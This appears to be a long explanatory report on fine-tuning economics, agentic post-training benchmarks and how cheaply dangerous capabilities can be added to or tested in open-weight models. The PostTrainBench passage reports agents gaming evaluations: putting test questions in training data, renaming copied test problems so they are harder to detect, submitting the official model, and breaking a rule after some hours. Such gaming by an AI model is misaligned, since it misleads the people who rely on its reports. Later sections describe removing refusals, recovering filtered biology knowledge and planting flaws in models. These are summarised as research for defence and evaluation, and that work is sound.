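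The developer also inherits whatever the supplier put into the model. Chen and colleagues say they have no control over the data used to train Qwen. Qwen3.5-397B scored 51.5 on their test of political neutrality. A first round of retraining raised this to 85.3 and took about 210 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,100 at the price above. Staff probably cost more, since Thomson Reuters had a dedicated team of lawyers working on bias, neutrality and toxic behaviour.

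Fine-tuning through a supplier's own service makes the customer more dependent on that supplier, because the customer does not normally receive the weights. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs either, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of services it is retiring.

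Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. But after January, customers can't fine-tune them further on new data or to correct mistakes, and will eventually have to move to another supplier. They can reuse their examples and tests there, but will have to repeat the tuning, the final run and the evaluation, much as in the second column of the invented budget.

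Another supplier can offer the same model on different terms. Microsoft (2026), which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud, planned in February to allow fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 until the base model's retirement and to keep the fine-tuned versions running for another year. It published this schedule before OpenAI's announcement in May, so a customer would need to check that it still applies.

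The owner of an open-weight model cannot remotely withdraw copies that developers have already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new versions or release them under stricter terms. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company can become less dependent on the owner by building each new model on its own previous one. This preserves the earlier training, but it also keeps the old architecture and misses the improvements in newer open models. Kardos-Nyheim expects Thomson to keep switching to better base models as they appear. A team that plans to do the same should favour spending on data and tests, which it can reuse with the next model, over long tuning of one model.

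## How much faster experiments become

A fine-tuning run can be dozens of times shorter than a pre-training run without making research dozens of times faster, because training is only one part of an experiment. The cycle time is the time from one experimental idea to the result that decides the next one:

cycle time = data preparation + training + evaluation + deciding what to try next

Suppose training takes R days and the other three parts together take W days. If fine-tuning makes training k times shorter and leaves the rest alone, the whole cycle gets faster by a factor of

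(R + W) ÷ (R/k + W)

This factor stays below (R + W) ÷ W, however large k becomes. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole program gets when only part of it is sped up.

As an illustration, compare a 33-day pre-training run, as long as Arcee's for Trinity Large, with a 10-hour fine-tune. In both cases, the team also spends 8 days on data, tests and decisions (an invented figure). Training is 33 × 24 ÷ 10 ≈ 79 times shorter, but the cycle is only about 5 times shorter:

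| Other work per cycle | Cycle from scratch | Cycle with fine-tuning | Gain | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 41 days | 8.4 days | 4.9 times | 5.1 times |
| 1 day | 34 days | 1.4 days | 24 times | 34 times |

If each experiment also takes 8 days of other work, the team gets about 9 results a year training from scratch and 43 with fine-tuning. Speeding up the fine-tuning run then helps little. Cutting it from 10 hours to 5 shortens the experiment cycle by 2.5%, while saving one day of other work shortens it by 12%.

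The time for other work, W, is seldom the same for fine-tuning and training from scratch. If W is 1 day for fine-tuning and 8 days for training from scratch, fine-tuning makes the experiment 29 times faster. If W is three weeks for both because experts have to mark the answers, the experiment is only 2.5 times faster. An estimate of how much fine-tuning speeds up research therefore depends at least as much on W as on the length of the training run, but papers seldom report W.

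### Many fine-tunes for the price of one model

A team can also use the saving to run more experiments at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model priced earlier took about 20,000 GPU-hours from scratch, and a billion-token fine-tune of it takes about 36:

20,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 550

The same 256 GPUs can run 32 fine-tunes at once, with eight GPUs each. All 550 fine-tunes finish in about 17 rounds of four and a half hours, or a little over three days, the same time as the single from-scratch run.

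If the team plans all 550 experiments in advance, though, none can use the result of another. This works well for a search over learning rates, where the options are known beforehand, but badly for a problem where the team chooses each attempt based on how the last one failed. To learn from each round of 32 before starting the next, the team has to stop 16 times to read the results and prepare new runs. If each stop takes a day, the experiments take about 19 days instead of three.

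At the $10,000 per model in the previous section's invented budget, having experts mark all 550 models would cost $5.5 million, compared with $35,000 for all the training. The team would have to rely on automatic tests and have experts mark only the few models that score best.

The team would also have to allow for luck. Suppose all 550 models are equally good, with a true accuracy of 30%, and each answers 150 questions. The standard error of a score is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 150), or about 3.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of 550 scores will typically be about three standard errors too high, at around 41%. That apparent 11-point gain would be due entirely to chance, so the team needs to retest the top-scoring models on a second set of questions.

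### Small models trained from scratch

These comparisons overstate the advantage of fine-tuning, because researchers who train from scratch do not train a full-size model for every idea. They test ideas on small models and start the expensive run after settling most of the choices.

Such small runs have become very cheap. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, released nanochat, an open-source project for training a small chatbot. Goldman (2025), in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?*, put the cost at about $100 on a single GPU server. By January 2026, Karpathy could use the same code to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, in about three hours. Willison (2026) quotes his figures:

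| | GPT-2 in 2019 | nanochat in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 TPU v3 chips | 8 Nvidia H100s |
| Training time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours |
| Cost | about $43,000 | about $73 |

The two models are comparable only on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. Still, pre-training this model from random weights takes about 24 GPU-hours (eight GPUs for three hours), which is less GPU time than the 36-hour fine-tune above.

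Karpathy's autoresearch project uses even shorter runs. An AI agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) changes the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes, checks its score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. The human only edits a text file of instructions, according to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List). Five-minute runs allow up to 12 experiments an hour on one GPU, or nearly 100 in a night. W is almost zero because there is no data preparation, evaluation is automatic, and the agent decides what to try next.

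Results from such small models are useful only if they hold for larger ones. VibeCodeHQ, a secondary source, reports that Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements in roughly 48 hours on a 12-layer model, and that all of them also worked on 24-layer models. If that is right, it is encouraging, but a 24-layer model of this kind is only about as capable as GPT-2, so the result does not show that the changes would help a model a thousand times larger.

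A fairer comparison counts the whole project. Suppose a team wants to try 20 ideas, one after another, and each takes a day of other work. The finished model then needs 8 more days of other work. A from-scratch team tests the ideas on three-hour models and trains the full-size model once, while a fine-tuning team tests each idea on the full-size model and keeps the best result. (Apart from the 33 days and the three hours, the numbers are invented.)

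from scratch: 20 × 1.125 + 33 + 8 ≈ 64 days

fine-tuning: 20 × 1.42 + 8 ≈ 36 days

Fine-tuning is now about 1.7 times faster, and the difference comes from the one 33-day run. If results from the small models mislead the team and it has to repeat the final 41 days, fine-tuning is about 2.9 times faster. Both figures are well below the 24-fold speedup in the first table, which is based on a 33-day run for every idea.

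Researchers can train small models from scratch to answer questions about training, such as which architecture, batch size or text collection lowers the loss fastest. Between January and March 2026, nanochat's contributors cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from three hours to about two. Lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches helped, but the biggest single improvement came from changing the dataset. Fine-tuning can't replace these experiments, because the base model's architecture and pre-training data are already fixed.

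An experiment needs a capable base model when it studies something a small model can't do at all. If every version scores zero on hard mathematics, the scores can't show which version is better. Reinforcement learning has an even stricter requirement, since it needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a model solves a problem one time in five, eight attempts will include at least one success 83% of the time. That chance falls to 0.8% if the model solves the problem one time in a thousand, so it learns nothing from nearly all the compute.

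A middle option is to fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model first, as Cursor did for Composer 2. For questions about reasoning, tool use or specialist knowledge, this is probably the fairest comparison with full-size fine-tuning.

### What AI agents can do in ten hours

The 24-fold gain requires the other work to take no more than a day. People can rarely find data, write training code, run tests and interpret the results that quickly, but AI agents might. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents could do all of this without human help.

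Each agent received a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and 10 hours on one H100, but no starter code or training data. The four base models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and the seven benchmarks covered mathematics, programming, science, function calling (producing correctly formatted commands for other software), medical advice and creative writing. The agent had to submit a trained model for each of the 28 combinations of base model and benchmark. It could not train on test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. Another language model checked for violations, and a run that broke the rules received the base model's score.

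The scores below are averages over all 28 combinations, with more weight on benchmarks where the developers' own fine-tuning had gained less:

| Model tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model, no examples in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Base model, a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| After fine-tuning by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official instruction-tuned version | 51.1% |

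The best agent, Opus 4.6, tripled the base model's score, but putting examples in the base model's prompt achieved more than half of that improvement without any training. Examples help because base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. Opus 4.6's remaining lead came mostly from function calling, where it scored 75.9% and the base model with examples scored 1.7%. Its fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the base models with examples on school mathematics and programming.

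Agents sometimes beat a model's developers at fine-tuning it for a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. The agent used ten GPU-hours and official fine-tuning takes thousands, but this difference overstates the saving because Google was making a general assistant, while the agent only had to do well on one test. The same mismatch arises when comparing BERT's four days of pre-training with its one hour of fine-tuning.

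Giving agents more time helped less than one might expect. After one hour, they averaged about 10 to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours. Many agents quit long before the limit, and in trial runs with a 20-hour limit, they often stopped before the tenth hour.

Choosing too large a training set can waste much of the time available for fine-tuning. Opus 4.5 had 10 hours to improve Gemma-3-4B at writing Python functions, and began by training it on about 203,000 examples. At the speed recorded in the training log, this would have taken 15 hours. The run timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, 38% of the way through. Opus then trained the model on 20,000 examples, and it scored 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples scored 37.3%. The whole attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the failed first run used about 60%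 of that. Estimating the total training time from the first hundred steps would have revealed the mistake within minutes.

The attempt cost $4.62 in agent fees, plus at most $30 for the GPU. Over all 28 combinations, GPU rental came to at most $840, and agent fees ranged from under $35 to about $910. Each fine-tuned model therefore cost $30 to $65, including trial runs and evaluation, far less than the human work cost in the earlier budget. But these projects used existing automatic tests and public data, so they avoided the two items that took Thomson Reuters and Bridgewater so much effort.

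Agents also cheated by raising the score without improving the ability it is supposed to measure. Rank and colleagues call this reward hacking. In one round of checks, they counted 23 cases across five agents, involving test material in the training data or other forbidden shortcuts. Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs.

Some of the cheating was crude. MiniMax M2.5 put all 448 questions from a science test into its training data, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-tuned model after several failed attempts at training. Opus 4.6 once copied programming problems from the test and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copies harder to find. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. At about seven hours, with poor results, it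 did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction was no longer in the text the agent could see.

This matters for speed because a contaminated run looks like quick progress. Someone has to inspect the data and code behind every surprising result, and the time this takes counts toward the cycle time. An automatic judge shortens the inspection, but it can flag clean runs and miss contaminated ones. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that produced the 89% result on function calling, trained on test data in some of its other function-calling runs. The judge presumably cleared the 89% run, but a developer would want to repeat it on fresh questions.

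Scores have risen since March. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November, the official results for version 1.1 included 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The rules changed between versions, so the exact gain is uncertain, but both scores are still well below the 51.1% that the developers themselves achieved.

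### Choosing the next experiment

Faster runs help little if each repeats the same idea with slightly different settings. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such repetition in 1,338 PostTrainBench trajectories, the complete records of what an agent did in one benchmark run. The average trajectory had 3.82 training runs and 13.80 evaluations.

Strategy here means the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages. Execution is everything else, including bug fixes, learning rates and data formats. Agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions (2.1%) from one training run to the next. Their first choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began with supervised fine-tuning of all the weights, and Codex CLI with LoRA or a similar method.

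Lim and colleagues conclude that agents execute reliably and are limited mainly by their choice of strategy. The first claim is generous, since only 900 of the 1,338 trajectories started any training, though those that did averaged 5.7 runs. The evidence about strategy is stronger, because they also tested what would make an agent change its approach.

In these tests, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had 10 hours on four GPUs to fine-tune a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lim and colleagues gave the agent a journal of past experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed its models. With these additions, it closed 75.1% of the gap between the base model and the official version, up from 48.6%. The agent adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On the programming benchmark, it trained 14 supervised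 variants in a row and wrote a reinforcement learning script that it never ran.

Then they copied one run per benchmark at a midpoint and told the agent to switch to a particular alternative strategy. With the same remaining time, the redirected copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, it kept its strategy every time.

So a single human decision can help more than hours of further runs. But Lim and colleagues chose both the alternative and the moment to switch, and tried it on only one trajectory per benchmark, so the 17 points show what a good redirection can achieve, not an average one. Better execution also raised the average score by 15 points without any change of strategy. It seems too early to say whether strategy or execution is the main constraint. The tests also used an older Claude model, because later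 ones gave less stable results or trained on test data in preliminary runs.

Gao and colleagues tried to train an agent to fine-tune models. They turned published research datasets into 281 practice tasks, called RSI-Dojo, and recorded frontier models fine-tuning small models on these tasks. They kept the 324 sessions that avoided common mistakes and produced a better model, then fine-tuned two open-weight Qwen models on them. The smaller Qwen model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 7.72 to 16.46, and the larger one's rose from 13.08 to 29.95.

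Their count of training runs shows how little the number of experiments reveals about progress. Each agent worked on the same 28 combinations:

| Agent | Training runs | Share that improved on earlier results | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen model, before RSI-Dojo | 68 | 25% | 13.1 |
| Larger Qwen model, after RSI-Dojo | 175 | 35% | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 586 | 19% | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 522 | 21% | 27.8 |
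| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 41% | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202 | 49% | 36.4 |

GPT-5.4 ran nearly three times as many experiments as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but scored ten points lower. It had slightly more runs that improved the model (112 against 98), so its improvements must have been smaller on the whole. Gao and colleagues observed that it favoured many small steps, such as training LoRA on a few hundred examples. DeepSeek's agent also made large gains by training the small model on the output of a larger one, which it did in 10 runs. The rules allowed this, but GPT-5.4 never did it.

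More runs do help an agent that can barely complete any. Before training on RSI-Dojo, the larger Qwen model completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations, and afterwards it did so in all 28. Once an agent can complete runs, advice seems to save more time than extra attempts. When Gao and colleagues added warnings about common errors to the instructions for recording sessions, the average number of runs per session fell from 11.9 to 9.3, while the number that led to an improvement rose from 3.1 to 3.3.

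All these agents worked on small models with ready-made tests, and nobody timed people doing the same tasks. Fastino Labs (2026), which sells such an agent, announced in August that its agent had fine-tuned two versions of an open-weight Nvidia model, one for finance and one for healthcare, in under ten hours each. The company says a team would probably have needed weeks. If that means three weeks, the agent was about 50 times faster in calendar time, or about 12 times faster counting only the team's working hours, at 40 hours a week.

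That is a vendor's claim, and the press release describes no team that attempted the work. The agent also tries several configurations in parallel, so we can't tell from "ten hours" how many GPU-hours it used. The finance model's accuracy on one set of questions about company filings rose from 15.9% to 59.2%. Some of this large gain may come from learning the answer format, as in PostTrainBench. Fastino could check this by giving the original model a few worked examples in the prompt. To support the claim about weeks, Fastino would have to give a team and the agent the same task, data and hardware, and record how long each took to reach the same score.

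## How quickly dangerous capabilities can be produced

Fine-tuning lets people who could never train a large model themselves change what one can do, and some of them may want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Since a run can cost less than $100, it might seem that they could produce a dangerous model within days. That conclusion needs four premises, which must all hold for the same model and the same ability:

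1. A capable base model is available.
2. The ability it lacks is close to what it already knows.
3. The person doing the fine-tuning can get suitable data.
4. The resulting model helps someone cause harm in the real world, beyond scoring higher on a test.

A model's refusals hardly affect the argument, because anyone who has the weights can train them away cheaply.

### What a large budget added to gpt-oss

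In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tested the worst case by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity, then measuring how dangerous it had become. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch.

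OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to between $3.2 million and $6.3 million, so an adversary with a seven-figure budget could pay for the run itself. The adversary would still lack the expertise and the money for failed experiments. If those experiments added as much to the cost as they did for OpenAI in 2024, the total would be about ten times the cost of the run. For an adversary with this budget, published weights mainly reduce the need for expertise and failed experiments.

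Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model released in April 2025. On four of OpenAI's own biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training aimed at this weakness.

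OpenAI rates a model's biology capability High if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 below that level. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was also below High in both biology and cybersecurity.

Part of the measured gain in biology came from the model answering questions it had previously refused, rather than from new ability. On one test, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues also report real improvement, but there is no single figure for its share of the total gain.

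Another model might gain more from the same budget. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains from more of it. A base model with less of this training would have more room to improve. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model, though outside experts commented on the method.

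The comparison with other open-weight models, by contrast, probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues concluded that it added little to what people could already download, but they compared their tuned version with models that nobody had tuned for the same purpose. Those models would probably have scored higher with the same tuning.

These findings all concern a base model from August 2025. After fine-tuning, it performed about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a closed model released nearly four months earlier. The open-weight models available for fine-tuning have improved a lot since.

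### Waiting for a better base model

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6. So eight months after gpt-oss came out, anyone could download a model that, without further training, scored above o3. However, the index measures general ability, and the margins of error for o3 and Kimi K2.6 overlap.

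Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber capabilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, with closed models on short tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes a newer cyber estimate from October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures, based on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

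| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general | 93 days (about 3 months) |

AISI gives a range because GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks but only one from the previous November on the simulated networks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened.

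The lag also grows each day until a better open-weight model is released. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind the first closed model with the same score. By December 3, no open-weight model had overtaken it, and the lag had grown to 93 days. An estimate made on the day of a release is therefore close to the minimum. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was further behind, at 177 days.

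These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, found that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones, though some of the difference may arise because testers run open-weight models through outside companies that serve them badly. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

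A lag in months also doesn't show how much less capable the open-weight model is. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint test by AISI and CAISI found a similar result for Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model. Both findings are compatible with a lag of a few months, because closed models had just improved very quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

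Suppose somebody wants an ability that only the best closed models have now, and that fine-tuning today's open-weight models can't supply. They wait four months (122 days) for a better base model, then do 20 trial runs, one after another, at a day each. They can collect data while they wait. (The number and length of the runs are invented.)

waiting and training: 122 + 20 = 142 days

training ten times faster: 122 + 2 = 124 days

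base model released two months earlier: 61 + 20 = 81 days

Making the training ten times faster saves 13% of the time, while releasing the base model earlier saves 43%. As with the speed of experiments, the part that fine-tuning can't shorten limits the gain, and here that part is the wait for a base model. This is why the premise about the base model matters most of the four for an ability at the frontier.

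Once the weights are released, a person who has prepared data and tests in advance needs only the 20 days, or less if they run several trials at once. Defenders therefore can't count on much time after the release and have to use the lag before it. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before others get similar tools without the safeguards.

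Some people don't have to wait for a model's weights. The company that trained a closed model already has them, as would anyone who stole them. There is also no wait if an existing open-weight model is good enough for the purpose, and the other three premises then determine how long the project takes.

### Restoring what a developer left out

Some developers try to make the second premise false by leaving hazardous material out of pre-training. Fine-tuning then has to build an ability instead of redirecting one, which should cost more. The results so far depend heavily on the kind of model and which material was left out.

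*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Evo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers had left one class of sequences out of the training data because of the risk of misuse. Wei and colleagues built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the missing capabilities.

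Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on part of the missing class and tested it on close relatives they had held back. They first measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each position. A model that guesses at random among the four letters of DNA has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Within 0.72 GPU-hours, or about $1.26 at the $1.75 an hour used earlier, the model's perplexity on these relatives had fallen to the level of harmless sequences like those in its original training data.

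Recovery across more distant groups largely failed. In one case, a much longer run lowered the perplexity by about 20% but left it above the level for harmless sequences. In the other, it produced no significant improvement. Fine-tuning on one group therefore seems to help much more with close relatives than with distant ones, so a recovery achieved with little compute does not mean that the model regained the whole missing class.

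The second measure was how closely the model's ranking of mutations by effect matched laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. After 28.9 GPU-hours (about $51), Evo 2's average score had risen from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a comparable model trained on unfiltered data. Both scores are weak, since a correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranks.

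Evo 2 may have started with more relevant information than its initial score suggested. Wei and colleagues reached 0.159 on a similar test by fitting a simple formula to the model's internal activity, without changing its weights. If the information was already there, much of the apparent recovery in this score came from what filtering had never removed, and the 28.9 GPU-hours went into making it visible in the model's output.

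The 6.9-billion-parameter language model priced earlier took about 20,000 GPU-hours to pre-train. If pre-training Evo 2 had taken as many, it would have cost about 700 times as much as the longer fine-tuning run and 28,000 times as much as the short one. These ratios are only illustrations, because Evo 2 has a different architecture and different data. As with BERT, they also compare making a whole model with a much narrower job.

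Filtering remained effective much longer in a language model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data from which a filter had removed documents on potentially dangerous biology. The filter used less than 1% of the training compute, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

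They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject with up to 305 million tokens of relevant text, but had little success. Defences that developers add after pre-training failed more than ten times sooner, some of them even when the fine-tuning text had nothing to do with biology.

305 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the pre-training data. One attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which cost about $60 at $1.75 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues write that this much fine-tuning is not a lot in absolute terms, and an adversary who can spend $60 can probably spend $6,000. Their experiment shows that filtering is far better than the alternatives they tested, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it.

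The two studies' results probably differ because they measured different things. Closely related genetic sequences share most of their structure, so a model that has learned some of them can predict others. Facts in a text are harder to predict this way, since knowing one fact about a subject often gives no clue to the next. Evo 2's failure on distant groups fits this explanation, though nobody has tested the explanation directly.

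Lightly filtering training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology-related data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction, and the two did about equally well in biology after the same training to remove refusals.

Later work on filtering mostly uses medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pre-training. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after filtering whole documents as after unlearning, and 13 times as many after removing individual tokens. The advantage of filtering whole documents was much larger in *Deep Ignorance*, so it seems to vary with the subject or the test.

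In the same experiments, undoing the filtering took less fine-tuning in larger models, as a share of their pre-training compute. A filter that appears strong on a small research model may therefore be weaker, in relative terms, on the larger models that people would want to misuse.

Developers may be able to make dangerous capabilities harder to add through fine-tuning than filtering alone does. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead confined the unwanted knowledge to one part of the model for later removal, and found this about as hard to reverse as strict filtering.

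The reason filtered models recover slowly isn't settled. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models and argues that missing information may not be the only cause, because the order in which models recover can also depend on how their weights are arranged. If that is right, a slow recovery in one test is weaker evidence that the next attempt will also be slow.

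Developers have to add all these defences before they publish the weights, and the defences protect only the models that have them. A person looking for a base model can choose an unfiltered one, so a filter delays them only until somebody releases an equally capable model without one.

### What the data costs

O'Brien and colleagues think that data, not compute, may become the main obstacle. They used an existing research dataset that, together with its accompanying tests, had cost over $200,000 to make, more than 3,000 times the $60 cost of one of their attacks. They estimate that a dataset for fine-tuning alone might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert work, and that hazardous material would be harder to assemble than their fairly harmless stand-in.

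Wallace and colleagues, working from the attacker's side, likewise write that building some of their datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. This limits who benefits from fine-tuning, because the people who most need a model's help are the least able to make the data for it. But an expert could share a dataset or a finished model, and then the novice would need neither money nor skill for the training.

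Fine-tuning a model for dangerous capabilities is easier in cybersecurity than in biology, because a program can check automatically whether an attack on a practice system succeeded. In biology, the final check is a laboratory experiment, which is slow and expensive. Training can use written questions instead, but the model then learns to answer questions rather than to produce work that would pass the laboratory test.

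A model may also need no training data if someone puts the information in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This gets around the filter, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage could read it themselves, so the model adds less.

### From a test score to harm

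None of the biology results above measures whether anyone could make a weapon. Perplexity measures how statistically familiar a sequence is to a model, but a familiar sequence may not work. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 models of genetic sequences and found that statistical likelihood did not reliably match biological function. The models also did worse on groups distant from their training data, which agrees with the result for Evo 2.

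Wei and colleagues write that their findings don't directly indicate a real-world threat, that the scores remain modest and that nobody could readily exploit them. Even a model that scored much better would only produce predictions, and somebody would still need the materials, equipment and practical skill to act on them.

The multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance* are also indirect measures. They test whether a model knows facts related to dangerous work, but a person can know all the facts and still fail at that work. Only trials with people can measure whether a model helps such a person. The tests are more informative when a model fails them, because a tuned model that can't find the errors in a written protocol probably can't guide a novice through a real one.

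In cybersecurity, a test can resemble the real harm much more closely, because the target is software and an attack on it either works or doesn't. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far through it as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released about seven months earlier, and cost an estimated $46 per attempt, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI had not tuned GLM-5.2 for the task. However, AISI's simulated networks are easier to attack than well-protected real ones, because no defenders react and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm.

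In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published security fixes for a web browser into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. That price is presumably for running the model. If so, the ability came with the downloaded weights, and an attacker would not have to fine-tune the model to get it.

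## How quickly dangerous capabilities can be tested

Cheap fine-tuning helps people who test for dangerous capabilities as well as those who would misuse them. A developer can train a copy of a new model to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the original, and a researcher can give a model a known flaw to study it. The training often takes only hours or days, but some of the tests that follow need people in a laboratory for weeks.

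### Worst-case fine-tuning before a release

A model's normal test scores can understate what an attacker could make it do, because it may refuse to answer or have had little practice with the attacker's tools. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which left the tuned model roughly level with o3 or somewhat below it, shows how a developer can correct for this:

1. Remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none.
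2. Train on the dangerous subject, with tools. The biology training included a web browser, and the cybersecurity training used practice hacking challenges.
3. Keep the final test separate. In cybersecurity, they trained mainly on school- and college-level challenges, used a second set to decide when to stop, and scored the model on professional-level ones.
4. Compare the result with models that people can already use.

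They could also react to early results, which is why they added the extra training on laboratory protocols.

A low score is more reassuring when the tester used a strong training method, because an attacker is then less likely to have a better one. OpenAI used its most effective reinforcement learning, which few attackers have. An outside tester with weaker methods would learn less from the same low score.

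### Models with a planted flaw

Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They choose a flaw, fine-tune a model on examples of it, check that the model shows it, and then test methods for detecting it. Because they know which flaw the model has, they can measure how well each method finds it.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained in 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained one LoRA adapter on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and another on 40,000 documents describing it. The models often disclosed their behaviours when asked, so the team used two methods to train further adapters to prevent this.

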